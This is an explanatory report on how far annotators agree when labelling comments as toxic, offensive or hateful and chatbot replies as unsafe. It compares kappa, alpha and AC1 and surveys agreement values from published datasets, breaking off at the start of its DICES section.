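# Annotator agreement on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety labels

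## What do annotators judge, and how is their agreement measured?

Annotator agreement is the degree to which people who independently label the same texts choose the same labels. Researchers in linguistics, medicine and the social sciences have measured it for decades. It now matters in practice for moderating online speech and training chatbots, where companies pay people to mark comments as toxic or hateful and chatbot replies as unsafe, then build automatic systems from those labels. The people who assign the labels are called annotators, though many papers write "rater" or "coder". An item is the comment, prompt, reply or whole conversation being labeled.

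### The labels and their uses

An invented comment under a news story about housing shows how three labels differ: "You lot turn up, grab the flats and never do a day's work." A toxicity label records whether a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion, and many readers would say this one is. A hate speech label records whether a text attacks people for a group characteristic such as race or religion, which here depends on who "you lot" are. An annotator might well say yes if the story were about refugees, but probably not if it were about students. An offensiveness label is looser and records whether the text gives offence, and often how much.

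In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed internet users German tweets about the European refugee crisis and asked whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. They give the remark that "the refugees will live off our money" as an example of a hard case. It clearly generalises and may be unfair, but the definitions then in use did not make clear whether it was hate speech.

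Annotators also label chatbot conversations for safety, helpfulness and preference. Suppose a user mentions a sore throat and some leftover antibiotics, and the chatbot replies with a dose and advice to see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. For a safety label, annotators mark a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe, often adding a category of harm such as dangerous medical advice. One annotator may mark this reply unsafe because it gives a dose for a prescription drug, while another may think the warning is enough. For a helpfulness label, they rate how well a reply serves the request, and this one does fairly well because it gives the dose the user wanted. For a preference label, they pick the better of two replies. If the other reply gives no dose and sends the user to a pharmacist, the same annotator could reasonably choose the first reply as more helpful and the second as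 more harmless.

This report uses "harm label" for toxicity, hate speech, offensiveness and safety labels. One item may carry many of them. For example, *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) analysed DICES-350, a dataset in which annotators judged 350 conversations on 16 dimensions of safety. In those conversations, people deliberately tried to get bad replies from the chatbot.

Harm labels were first used for content moderation. Developers train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on thousands of labelled comments. As Prabhakaran and colleagues describe, developers now also use human labels to build guardrails that stop chatbots from producing harmful text, and to adjust the chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for replies that people rate highly. Labels are also used for testing, so when a company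 reports that its filter catches a certain share of unsafe replies, annotators usually decided which replies were unsafe.

Researchers measure agreement because they have no known correct labels to check annotators' answers against. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. With harm labels, annotators may also read a comment the same way but differ over what counts as an insult. Agreement does not prove that a label is correct, because two annotators can share a prejudice and choose the same wrong label.

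Agreement can show whether a new group would produce the same labels only if the annotators work independently from written instructions and the researchers report how they chose the annotators. Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments*, recruited trained volunteers with ties to the LGBT+ community and settled the final labels in guided meetings. Discussion may well be a good way to label homophobic abuse, but agreement measured after such a meeting would be little evidence of agreement before it. The two annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media commentary, also discussed their differences, but the study reports their agreement before the discussion.

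### From raw agreement to kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. It can be high even when annotators never agree on where a rare label applies. In *Inter-annotator Agreement*, Artstein (2017) describes a text of more than 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to passages about the renaming of genes. Two annotators searching for these passages could each mark a completely different 200 words and symbols and still agree on 98% of the text.

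Chance-corrected measures deal with this by subtracting the agreement that the annotators' overall label frequencies would produce anyway. The kappa family uses the formula

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed raw agreement, written as a number between 0 and 1, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the room for improvement above chance, and the top is how much of that room the annotators filled. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree no more than chance would have them do, and negative when they do worse than that.

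Chance-corrected agreement coefficients estimate Pe, the agreement expected by chance, from a model of how annotators would label items if their choices were unrelated. The coefficients differ in the model they use. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who have labelled the same items. Its Pe is the share of items the first annotator marked unsafe multiplied by the share the second marked unsafe, plus the same product for "safe".

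Fleiss's kappa is used when each item has several annotators. Its observed agreement, Po, is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. If two of three annotators call a reply unsafe and one calls it safe, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 0.33. For Pe, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels, squared each label's share of the total and added the squares. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that the measure assumes every item has the same number of labels.

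Large labelling projects often break that assumption, since annotators come and go and each sees only part of the data. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Its formula works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item. De is the disagreement one would expect after pairing labels at random from the whole dataset, regardless of which item they belonged to. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, also builds in a distance between labels. For unordered labels every mismatch counts as 1. On an offensiveness scale from 1 to 6, the user of alpha can make a 1 against a 6 count for much more than a 3 against a 4. (Cohen's kappa has a weighted version that does the same for two annotators.)

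With unordered labels and plenty of data, alpha and Fleiss's kappa are almost equal because both pool the annotators' label frequencies. Cohen's kappa keeps the two annotators' frequencies separate, so it can differ slightly. In an example from Artstein and Poesio with 70% raw agreement, the pooled calculation gives 0.341 and Cohen's gives 0.348. The choice between these measures rarely changes a conclusion about harm labels.

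K. L. Gwet proposed two agreement statistics, AC1 for unordered labels and AC2 for ordered ones. Researchers use them mainly when one label is much more common than the other, which is called label skew. AC1 uses the kappa formula with a different Pe, the agreement expected by chance, so it can give a different score from kappa on the same data. For two labels, Pe is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the annotators marked unsafe.

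### One raw agreement, two verdicts

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe and agree on 800 of them. Whether that is good agreement depends on how those 800 split between safe and unsafe.

| | Balanced sample | Skewed sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 400 | 50 |
| Both say safe | 400 | 750 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 100 | 100 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 100 | 100 |
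| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Pe for Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Pe for AC1 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In the balanced sample, each annotator marks half the replies unsafe. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the skewed sample, each marks only 150 replies unsafe, or 15%. Expected agreement rises to 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.255. The annotators exceed it by only 0.055, and kappa falls to 0.055 / 0.255 = 0.22. Alpha is also 0.60 for the first sample and 0.22 for the second. AC1 rises in the skewed sample because its Pe falls to 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255, which gives 0.545 / 0.745 = 0.73.

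The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which replies are unsafe. Of the 150 replies that the first annotator marked unsafe, the second marked only 50, or a third, compared with 400 of 500 in the balanced sample. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to this share, which is the chance that when one annotator uses the rare label, the other does too. They accept that a low kappa alongside high raw agreement looks like a paradox, and that labels in a heavily skewed dataset can be mostly correct even when kappa is low, but they still consider the low value justified. When almost every reply is safe, an annotator who clicks "safe" without reading will agree with colleagues nearly all the time, so only agreement on the rare label can show whether annotators are distinguishing safe replies from unsafe ones.

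Supporters of Gwet's AC1 argue that kappa miscalculates chance agreement. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) sets out Gwet's derivation, which assumes that annotators are certain about some items and toss a fair coin for the rest. When at least one annotator tosses a coin, the two agree by luck half the time. The share of items involving a coin toss is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of the labels, assuming more guessing the closer they are to an even split. For the skewed sample, the estimate is 51% of items, and half of that gives the chance agreement of 0.255 in the table. Chance agreement calculated this way can never exceed 0.5. By this reasoning, kappa's figure of 0.745 is far too high because it treats the annotators' agreement on hundreds of harmless replies as mostly luck, when they recognised those replies correctly.

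*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, makes the practical case for AC1 over kappa using diagnoses of personality disorder. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of assessors reached raw agreement of 88% to 100%. The pair with the lowest kappa, 0.565, had an AC1 of 0.757. A clinician who saw only the kappa might lose confidence in a sound diagnosis. Kappa is also hard to defend in the extreme case where one annotator never uses the rare label. Po and Pe are then equal, so kappa is exactly zero however often the two annotators agree. This happened in parts of the data in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, while raw agreement and AC1 stayed high.

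Vach and Gerke answer that AC1 uses the wrong baseline for observed agreement. If two annotators each mark a share q of items positive, 2q(1 − q) is the probability that they *disagree* by chance. It shrinks as the skew grows, so AC1 rises just when agreement becomes easier to get. If two annotators each mark 90% of items positive, they must agree on at least 80% of them, and at that minimum AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. In the skewed sample of replies, two people who marked 15% of replies unsafe at random would score an AC1 of about 0.66. Two who never agreed that a reply was unsafe would still score 0.60. In the balanced sample, annotators get that score when each agrees with four in five of the other's unsafe labels.

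For most harm labels this is a strong argument for kappa, since the aim is usually to find the rare bad item. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives the example of engineers checking an aircraft for a list of possible defects. The engineers leave nearly every box empty, and their agreement that a part is sound is valuable, provided they really looked. The paper also cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than kappa did when samples were small and skewed. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports that experts still disagree about which estimates of chance agreement are legitimate.

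Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main measure in advance and to report raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it. Otherwise, researchers could compute both measures, then publish 0.73 and leave out 0.22. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models as safety annotators, follows part of this advice. It reports alpha, Cohen's kappa and raw agreement together, on the grounds that safety labels are often skewed.

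### What counts as high agreement

Two sets of thresholds are common. Krippendorff, writing for content analysis (the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences), asked for an alpha of at least 0.80 and allowed tentative conclusions from about 0.67. Landis and Koch, writing in 1977 about medical data, labeled kappa values as poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.

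Landis and Koch's scale and Krippendorff's thresholds can rate the same result very differently. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch but too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. Ross and his co-authors found alphas between 0.18 and 0.29 among internet users, which they called very low against Krippendorff's thresholds. Landis and Koch would call the upper end of that range "fair". On a scale by Fleiss, everything below 0.40 is poor. *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography*, a study of stroke scans, cites that scale as one of the most common.

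Both are conventions, and no calculation shows that harm labels become usable at 0.80 or useless at 0.66. Krippendorff was cautious about the lower figure from the start and, according to Artstein and Poesio, later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". The level a project needs depends on how it will use the labels. The verbal grades are also meant for kappa, not for every agreement measure. Vach and Gerke object to using them with AC1, which is often much larger than kappa when the labels are skewed. Changing the formula alone can therefore lift a result from "fair" to "substantial", as it would for the skewed sample of replies.

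### Why the values do not form a ranking

Alpha values depend on the rating scale, the annotators and the items. Comparing them across papers therefore can't reliably show that people agree more about one kind of harm than another, even when every paper uses the same measure.

Krippendorff shows how the scale affects alpha, using a small dataset in which four observers give 12 items values from 1 to 5, with some values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as quantities with equal steps. The same judgments can thus fall below or above the 0.80 threshold. Alpha rises because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values, which count as smaller disagreements once the values have an order. A study with a six-point offensiveness scale can therefore report a higher alpha than a study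 with a yes-or-no question, even if its annotators don't agree any more closely.

The number of categories also affects raw agreement. Two people who choose at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, and with three labels they agree a third of the time. But where annotators may tick several categories of harm, a long list of safety categories, most of which never apply, raises raw agreement. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People disagree about which animal it shows but agree that it shows no other, so every irrelevant animal on the list raises raw agreement.

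Agreement can also depend on who the annotators are. Before their survey, Ross and colleagues labelled several hundred tweets themselves and reached an alpha of 0.38, higher than any the internet users they surveyed reached. The users judged a different set of just 20 tweets, so the comparison can't show whether expertise explains the gap. Close colleagues may also agree because they know what the research is for, and people with only the written instructions could not reproduce that agreement. Demographic background can matter too. Prabhakaran and colleagues measure agreement within a demographic group and divide it by the group's agreement with everyone else. If the ratio is above 1, members agree with each other more than with outsiders, and a project can raise its alpha by recruiting only from that group.

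Alpha also depends on which items are annotated, which is perhaps the easiest influence to overlook. Artstein constructs a case in which two annotators must spot offers, such as an offer of tea, among 100 questions and 100 statements. Alpha is 0.058 for the questions alone and 0.187 for the statements alone, so the annotators can hardly do the task. Yet alpha for all 200 items is 0.698, because both annotators can tell a question from a statement. The same effect appears in real data. When four annotators rated the coherence of a question-answering character's replies, alpha was 0.786 overall, 0.794 for replies on the topic and 0.097 for evasive ones. A harm dataset that mixes blatant slurs with cake recipes could also have a high alpha, which would not measure agreement on the comments that moderators argue over.

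Kappa also depends on what share of the replies are unsafe. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 10% of safe replies and 10% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of replies in any sample, but their kappa is 0.64 if half the replies are truly unsafe and about 0.25 if 5% are, even though they are equally accurate in both cases. A dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot will usually contain a larger share of unsafe replies than a random sample of ordinary use, and its kappa may be higher for that reason alone.

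Small samples make the figures even less certain, and James asks researchers to report a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, rather than a single number. Comparisons are most informative when one study holds other influences fixed, for instance by having the same people label the same replies for both safety and helpfulness, on scales of the same length. Even then, the two labels may be skewed to different degrees, so researchers need to report how often each label occurs alongside its kappa.

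## How far do people agree that a comment is toxic, offensive or hateful?

Crowds of paid annotators usually agree about harmful comments more often than chance would predict, but only modestly so. In most large English datasets from the past decade, chance-corrected agreement is between about 0.15 and 0.55. Small teams of trained annotators have reported agreement of 0.75 or more on questions that sound similar. The gap is partly due to which comments they labelled and partly due to how researchers chose the annotators.

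### Wikipedia and news comments

An early and very large set of labels comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) studied how common personal attacks were among 63 million talk page comments written between 2004 and 2015. They paid people on Crowdflower, a website for small online tasks, to label 115,737 of the comments, and trained a classifier to label the rest. At least ten annotators answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" for each of these 115,737 comments. They could tick an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, a quoted attack, another kind of attack, or no attack.

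Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, well below his lower threshold of 0.67. Wulczyn and colleagues considered it in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour. They also reported that most comments did not get a unanimous label, though one dissenter among ten annotators is enough to prevent that.

The researchers released the attack labels as *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, with some demographic data on the annotators. The wider project also collected toxicity labels for Wikipedia comments, again from ten annotators per comment. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) measured alpha on those labels separately among men and among women. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) cites the result as 0.5. Annotators therefore agreed about as much on toxicity, the broader question, as they did on attacks.

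Jigsaw, the Google unit where Thain and Dixon worked, also used Wikipedia comments for a public contest, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. The dataset has labels for whether each comment is toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards an identity. It includes only the final answer for each label, not the individual annotators' votes, so nobody can use it to calculate agreement.

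For *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (2025), Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues had 1,983 of the contest's comments relabelled and kept every vote. The annotators were master's students in data science, mostly from Eastern Europe and aged 19 to 26. Most comments got five votes. The students labelled each comment as an insult, an incitement to hate or violence, or neither, and the researchers merged the first two into "offensive". Alpha for whether a comment was offensive was 0.57. The sample left out comments that Jigsaw had marked as severe or put in several harmful categories, which were probably among the easiest to agree on.

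The researchers then read 60 comments on which the students had split three to two. They found that 46 contained something readers could fairly interpret either way, usually a harsh remark that might or might not be an insult. In one of these, an editor told another "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous", which criticises the edits and perhaps the person too. Twelve of the 60 attacked something other than a person. Only seven were plainly insults or incitement, and four were plainly neither. When the students had to mark the exact words that were vulgar, their agreement was barely above chance (alpha 0.05). The instructions defined vulgarity broadly, to include any language unfit for civilised discussion.

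Pachinger and colleagues found that the new labels broadly matched Jigsaw's. The largest mismatch was 155 comments that were labelled toxic in Jigsaw's data but that the students considered neither toxic nor vulgar. The researchers reviewed 50 of these and judged that 14 were not toxic, 12 could be labelled either way, and eight were toxic only under a broader definition, such as one that counts accusations of lying.

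Agreement was much lower on Civil Comments, a collection of about two million reader comments from news sites. Annotators labelled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic" (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019). Most comments had up to ten annotators, and some had more. Dutta and colleagues later drew five of the original labels for each of 25,500 comments and found an alpha of 0.136.

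Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had already collected a second set of labels for those 25,500 comments in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They recruited three pools of annotators in the United States: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identify as neither. Five annotators from each pool labelled every comment. Dutta and colleagues computed alpha within each pool and found 0.202 for the African American pool, 0.240 for the control pool and 0.268 for the LGBTQ pool. All three values are low, though higher than the 2017 value.

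These figures don't mean that annotators were close to guessing, because alpha falls when most comments get the same label. Goyal and colleagues limited the toxic material that their annotators would have to read, and when they averaged each pool's scores, only a few per cent of the comments came out as toxic. Two thirds of the comments also came from samples that mention African American or LGBTQ people, and the pools' scores differed more often on comments that mention these identities. To match the form of the 2017 data, Dutta and colleagues reduced the four answers to two and counted "Hard to Say" as not toxic, so an annotator who was unsure and one who answered "Toxic" count as disagreeing completely.

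Dutta and colleagues also gave 50 of the comments to ten people with experience of subjective labelling. Alpha for toxicity was 0.269 among the six people with at least five years' experience and 0.400 among the four with one year. Both groups agreed far more on profanity, with alphas of 0.586 and 0.813 respectively. The annotators could look for swear words, but to apply the toxicity definition they had to guess whether a comment would make other people leave the discussion. The researchers had chosen the 50 comments to cover different levels of earlier disagreement, so the sample probably had a larger share of hard cases than the full collection. With so few comments and people, the difference between the two groups is weak evidence that experience affects agreement.

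### The refugee-crisis study

Ross and colleagues tested whether a definition of hate speech would make annotators agree more, using the German tweets about refugees described earlier. They collected tweets from early 2016 with ten hashtags that people could use as insults, such as #RefugeesNotWelcome. They removed retweets, replies, near-duplicates and tweets with pictures or links, which readers might not understand without more context. They then randomly assigned 56 people to one of two versions of an online survey about 20 tweets.

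In one version, 25 people saw Twitter's rule on "hateful conduct" at the start and again above every tweet. The rule forbade promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, on grounds such as race, religion, gender identity or disability. The other 31 people saw no definition and relied on their own opinion. Both groups answered the same three questions, on hate speech, a ban and offensiveness.

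Alpha was low in both groups, from 0.18 to 0.29, and showing people the definition did not consistently raise it, though it did change some answers. People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets on average, against 17.6% for those who did not. They called fewer tweets hate speech, 32.6% against 40.3%, but in so small a study that difference could easily be chance. In all but 18 of 500 cases, they gave the same answer when asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned. Ross and colleagues infer that these people partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. That seems likely, since the definition shown above each tweet was a list of what Twitter did not allow.

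The two groups nevertheless ranked the tweets in much the same way. For each tweet, the researchers compared the share of each group that called it hate speech, and the two sets of shares had a correlation of 0.895. This is compatible with an alpha of around 0.2. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate how stable averages are, gives

r = k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

where a is the agreement between single annotators and k is the number of annotators in each average. With a = 0.2 and k = 25, r is 0.86, which is the correlation one would expect between the averages of two such groups. Any two people often disagreed about a tweet, but 25 people's average was fairly stable. Ross and colleagues suggest collecting many labels and averaging them, and warn that this does not make the individual labels any more reliable.

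The study is small, and its definition was a short platform rule without the worked examples that many labelling projects provide. It is good evidence that such a rule was not enough in 2016, but it can't show that detailed instructions would fail too. The researchers concluded that annotators needed clearer criteria.

### Social media posts, from 0.16 to 0.98

Agreement in two widely cited collections of English posts is close to the Wikipedia figure. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) collected 44,671 posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites, and three annotators in the United States or Canada labeled each one. When asked whether a post could be offensive to anyone (yes, maybe or no), annotators gave the same answer 76% of the time, with an alpha of 0.51. On whether the writer meant to offend, they agreed 75% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46.

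The same annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether a post was lewd and 94% of the time on whether its writer belonged to the group the post was about. Alpha was 0.62 for the first question and 0.17 for the second. Sap and colleagues attribute the low value partly to skew, since only about 5% of the answers on group membership were "yes", and partly to the difficulty of guessing who wrote a post.

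Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had three annotators label each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive speech or normal speech. The posts came from Twitter and from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following. Alpha was 0.46. The researchers used the majority label, but with only three annotators, one changed vote can change the result. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model whose output differed from the dataset's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and the distinction between offensive and hateful was applied inconsistently. The researchers didn't review the other 1,325 posts, so their count is little guide to how many of those labels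 were problematic.

The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) has a far higher published value. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83 for whether a tweet is offensive. That figure comes from a trial in which five experts labelled 21 tweets, so it doesn't measure agreement among the crowd workers who labelled the full dataset of 14,100 tweets. The first two crowd workers to label each tweet matched about 60% of the time. That is a stricter test, because they had to agree on whether the tweet was offensive, whether it had a target, and what kind of target it was.

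Other researchers used the same three-level scheme for tweets in Marathi, an Indian language. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Social Media Posts in Marathi* (2022) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for three native speakers, presumably averaged over pairs. Two experts reached a similar level of agreement on whether 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians were offensive, with an alpha of 0.75 according to *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026). Those comments are from HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset.

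*#MeTooMA* (Gautam, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) also used a small team of annotators. Its dataset covers the MeToo movement, in which people used Twitter to speak about sexual harassment and abuse. Three people with advanced degrees in clinical psychology and gender studies, rather than crowd workers, labelled 9,973 tweets on seven questions. Alpha was 0.92 for whether a tweet was relevant to the movement, 0.90 for whether it supported or opposed the movement, and 0.80 for sarcasm. Hate speech had the lowest alpha, 0.78. The paper's abstract gives the range as 0.79 to 0.93, slightly above the values in its results. Only about 7% of the tweets were hateful, so skewed labels don't always produce a low alpha.

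*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) reports lower agreement. Three crowd workers judged whether each of several thousand tweets was hateful. Raw agreement was 72%, Fleiss's kappa was 0.16 and AC1 was 0.58.

Rahman and colleagues also collected agreement scores from earlier work. The lowest was a Fleiss's kappa of 0.19, from Del Vigna and co-authors, who sorted Facebook comments into strong hate, weak hate and no hate. The highest was a Cohen's kappa of 0.982, from Bohra and co-authors, who used a yes-or-no label for posts that mix Hindi and English. This figure implies almost no disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with the other agreement scores researchers have reported, and other projects should not expect to match it.

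The table lists the agreement values alongside the study design choices that affected them. Most of the values are also dated, since platforms have changed their rules since 2016 and a new group of annotators might well judge the same comments differently.

| Source | Question | How researchers chose the items | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues, 2017 | Personal attack or not | Random comments plus comments by blocked users | 10 or more | alpha 0.45 |
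| Ross and colleagues, 2017 | Hate speech; ban; offensive from 1 to 6 | Hashtags | 25 or 31 | alpha 0.18–0.29 |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2023, on labels from 2017 | Toxic or not | News comments, two thirds from samples mentioning identity groups | 5 | alpha 0.14 |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2023, on labels from 2022 | Toxic or not | The same comments | 5 in each pool | alpha 0.20–0.27 |
| Pachinger and colleagues, 2025 | Offensive or not | By Jigsaw label, without severe cases | Mostly 5 | alpha 0.57 |
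| Sap and colleagues, 2019 | Offensive: yes, maybe, no | Offensive forums, hate sites, earlier datasets | 3 | alpha 0.51 |
| Mathew and colleagues, 2020 | Hateful, offensive or normal | Word lists | 3 | alpha 0.46 |
| Zampieri and colleagues, 2019 | Offensive or not | Keywords; 21 trial tweets | 5 | Fleiss's kappa 0.83 |
| Gautam and colleagues, 2019 | Hate speech | Keywords | 3 | alpha 0.78 |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2021 | Hateful or not | Classifiers' suggestions from a random sample | 3 | Fleiss's kappa 0.16 |

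### Why the values differ so much

The number of possible answers only partly explains how much annotators agree. The table has yes-or-no questions with agreement of 0.14 and 0.83. Rahman and colleagues observe that complex schemes typically produce lower agreement than yes-or-no questions, and their two extreme cases fit that pattern. Three unordered categories give annotators one more boundary to disagree about. In HateXplain, two people can both find a post objectionable but disagree about whether it is offensive or hateful. A graded scale can soften such differences, but agreement in the refugee-crisis study stayed in a narrow, low range even with the six-point offensiveness scale.

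The choice of items matters more, mainly because hateful comments are rare. Less than 3% of tweets are hateful, according to earlier work cited by Rahman and colleagues, so a random sample wastes most of the annotators' time. Wulczyn and colleagues began with 37,611 random comments, and a majority of annotators found an attack in 0.9% of them. They then added 78,126 comments that blocked users had written around the time of a block, and 16.9% of those were attacks.

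The hypothetical annotators from the previous section, who each mislabel 10% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, would agree at a kappa of 0.50 on the comments by blocked users but only 0.06 on the random comments, because far fewer of the random comments are harmful. The published alpha of 0.45 covers both samples together, and alpha for the random comments alone would very likely be lower. A moderator who reads every comment posted to a site sees something closer to the random sample.

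Researchers often search for slurs and other keywords to raise the share of hateful posts, but this can also make the posts more alike. Rahman and colleagues note that a single user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in one well-known collection of racist and sexist tweets. Once annotators have settled how to label that user's tweets, they could agree on nearly all the racist ones. Keyword searches also miss hateful posts that contain no known slur, which annotators might find harder to judge.

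Searching by keyword doesn't guarantee high agreement, however, because people also use slurs in jokes, quotations and friendly talk. Rahman and colleagues instead used classifiers to pick tweets that looked hateful from a large random sample. Only 14% of the selected tweets were labelled hateful by a majority of annotators. The classifiers probably picked many borderline tweets, which would help to explain the kappa of 0.16.

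For these reasons, a higher alpha in a newer paper is weak evidence of better annotation. Sap and colleagues describe their average alpha of 0.45 as substantially higher than those in earlier work, citing the refugee-crisis study as an example. Mathew and colleagues make a similar comparison for their 0.46. But nearly 45% of the answers on offensiveness in Sap and colleagues' data were "yes", and with a split that close to even, the same rate of raw agreement gives a much higher alpha than it would in Civil Comments, where the labels are less evenly split.

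Small teams produced every agreement value above 0.70 for offensiveness or hate speech in the datasets described here, apart perhaps from Bohra's. Having few annotators does not by itself raise alpha, because alpha is in effect an average over pairs. But members of a small team tend to have similar training and outlooks, and they can learn a shared way of handling hard cases. Gautam and colleagues' three experts studied written guidelines, practised on examples, and suggested changes to the definitions before they began, so they were partly applying rules they had helped to write. In Waseem's 2016 work on Twitter, which Rahman and colleagues cite, experts also agreed with each other more than crowd workers did.

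Expertise without that shared preparation seems to improve agreement less. Ross and his co-authors knew the research definitions of hate speech, but their agreement with each other was only 0.38. Dutta and colleagues' experienced annotators reached at most 0.40 on toxicity. No study here gave the same comments to prepared and unprepared experts, so this explanation is only a plausible reading of results from separate studies.

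Researchers also screen large crowds of annotators. Wulczyn and colleagues required annotators to pass a ten-question test, added more test questions during the work, and excluded the worst 2% or so of contributors. Mathew and colleagues ran a trial with 621 people and kept the 253 who classified posts accurately. Zampieri and colleagues discarded labels from people who failed their test questions. Such tests remove careless annotators, but they also favour people who share the researchers' idea of the right answer. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about African American and LGBTQ people out of their screening questions to avoid imposing a correct answer on the comments they wanted to study.

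Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and chose the one with the highest agreement. That is a sensible way to find a clear question, but it means that the agreement of 0.45 came from the best wording they tried. A website that asks its users about "abuse" with a different wording could easily get lower agreement.

Finally, researchers can raise measured agreement by dropping items. When Pachinger and colleagues combined their students' votes into final labels, they discarded comments with high disagreement, which raised alpha from 0.57 to 0.64. Rahman and colleagues discarded 274 tweets on which an annotator's final verdict was inconsistent with their earlier answers, but kappa was still only 0.16.

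Dropped items might also explain why two papers report different alphas for HateXplain. *Disagreeing Rationales* gives 0.42, while Mathew and colleagues give 0.46. Mathew and colleagues left 919 posts out of their analysis because the three annotators had chosen three different labels. If alpha for all 20,148 posts is 0.42, removing those 919 would raise it to about 0.46, given how common each label is in the dataset.

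## How far do people agree that a chatbot's reply is safe?

Two annotators from a large, varied pool agree on whether a chatbot conversation is safe only slightly more often than chance would predict. Small teams agree more, with kappas of roughly 0.35 to 0.55 in datasets from 2021 to 2024 and above 0.7 in several from 2026. Some of the newer teams answered much narrower questions, such as whether a reply flatters the user, which removes many of the choices people disagree on.

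### A hundred annotators for every conversation

The most thorough measurement comes from DICES, the collection that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations of at most five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot.

For DICES-990, 173 annotators in India and the United States each labelled some of the 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 labels. For DICES-350, 123 annotators in the United States each labelled all 350 conversations. The researchers excluded 19 of these annotators, for instance because they had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. That left 104 labels per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects.

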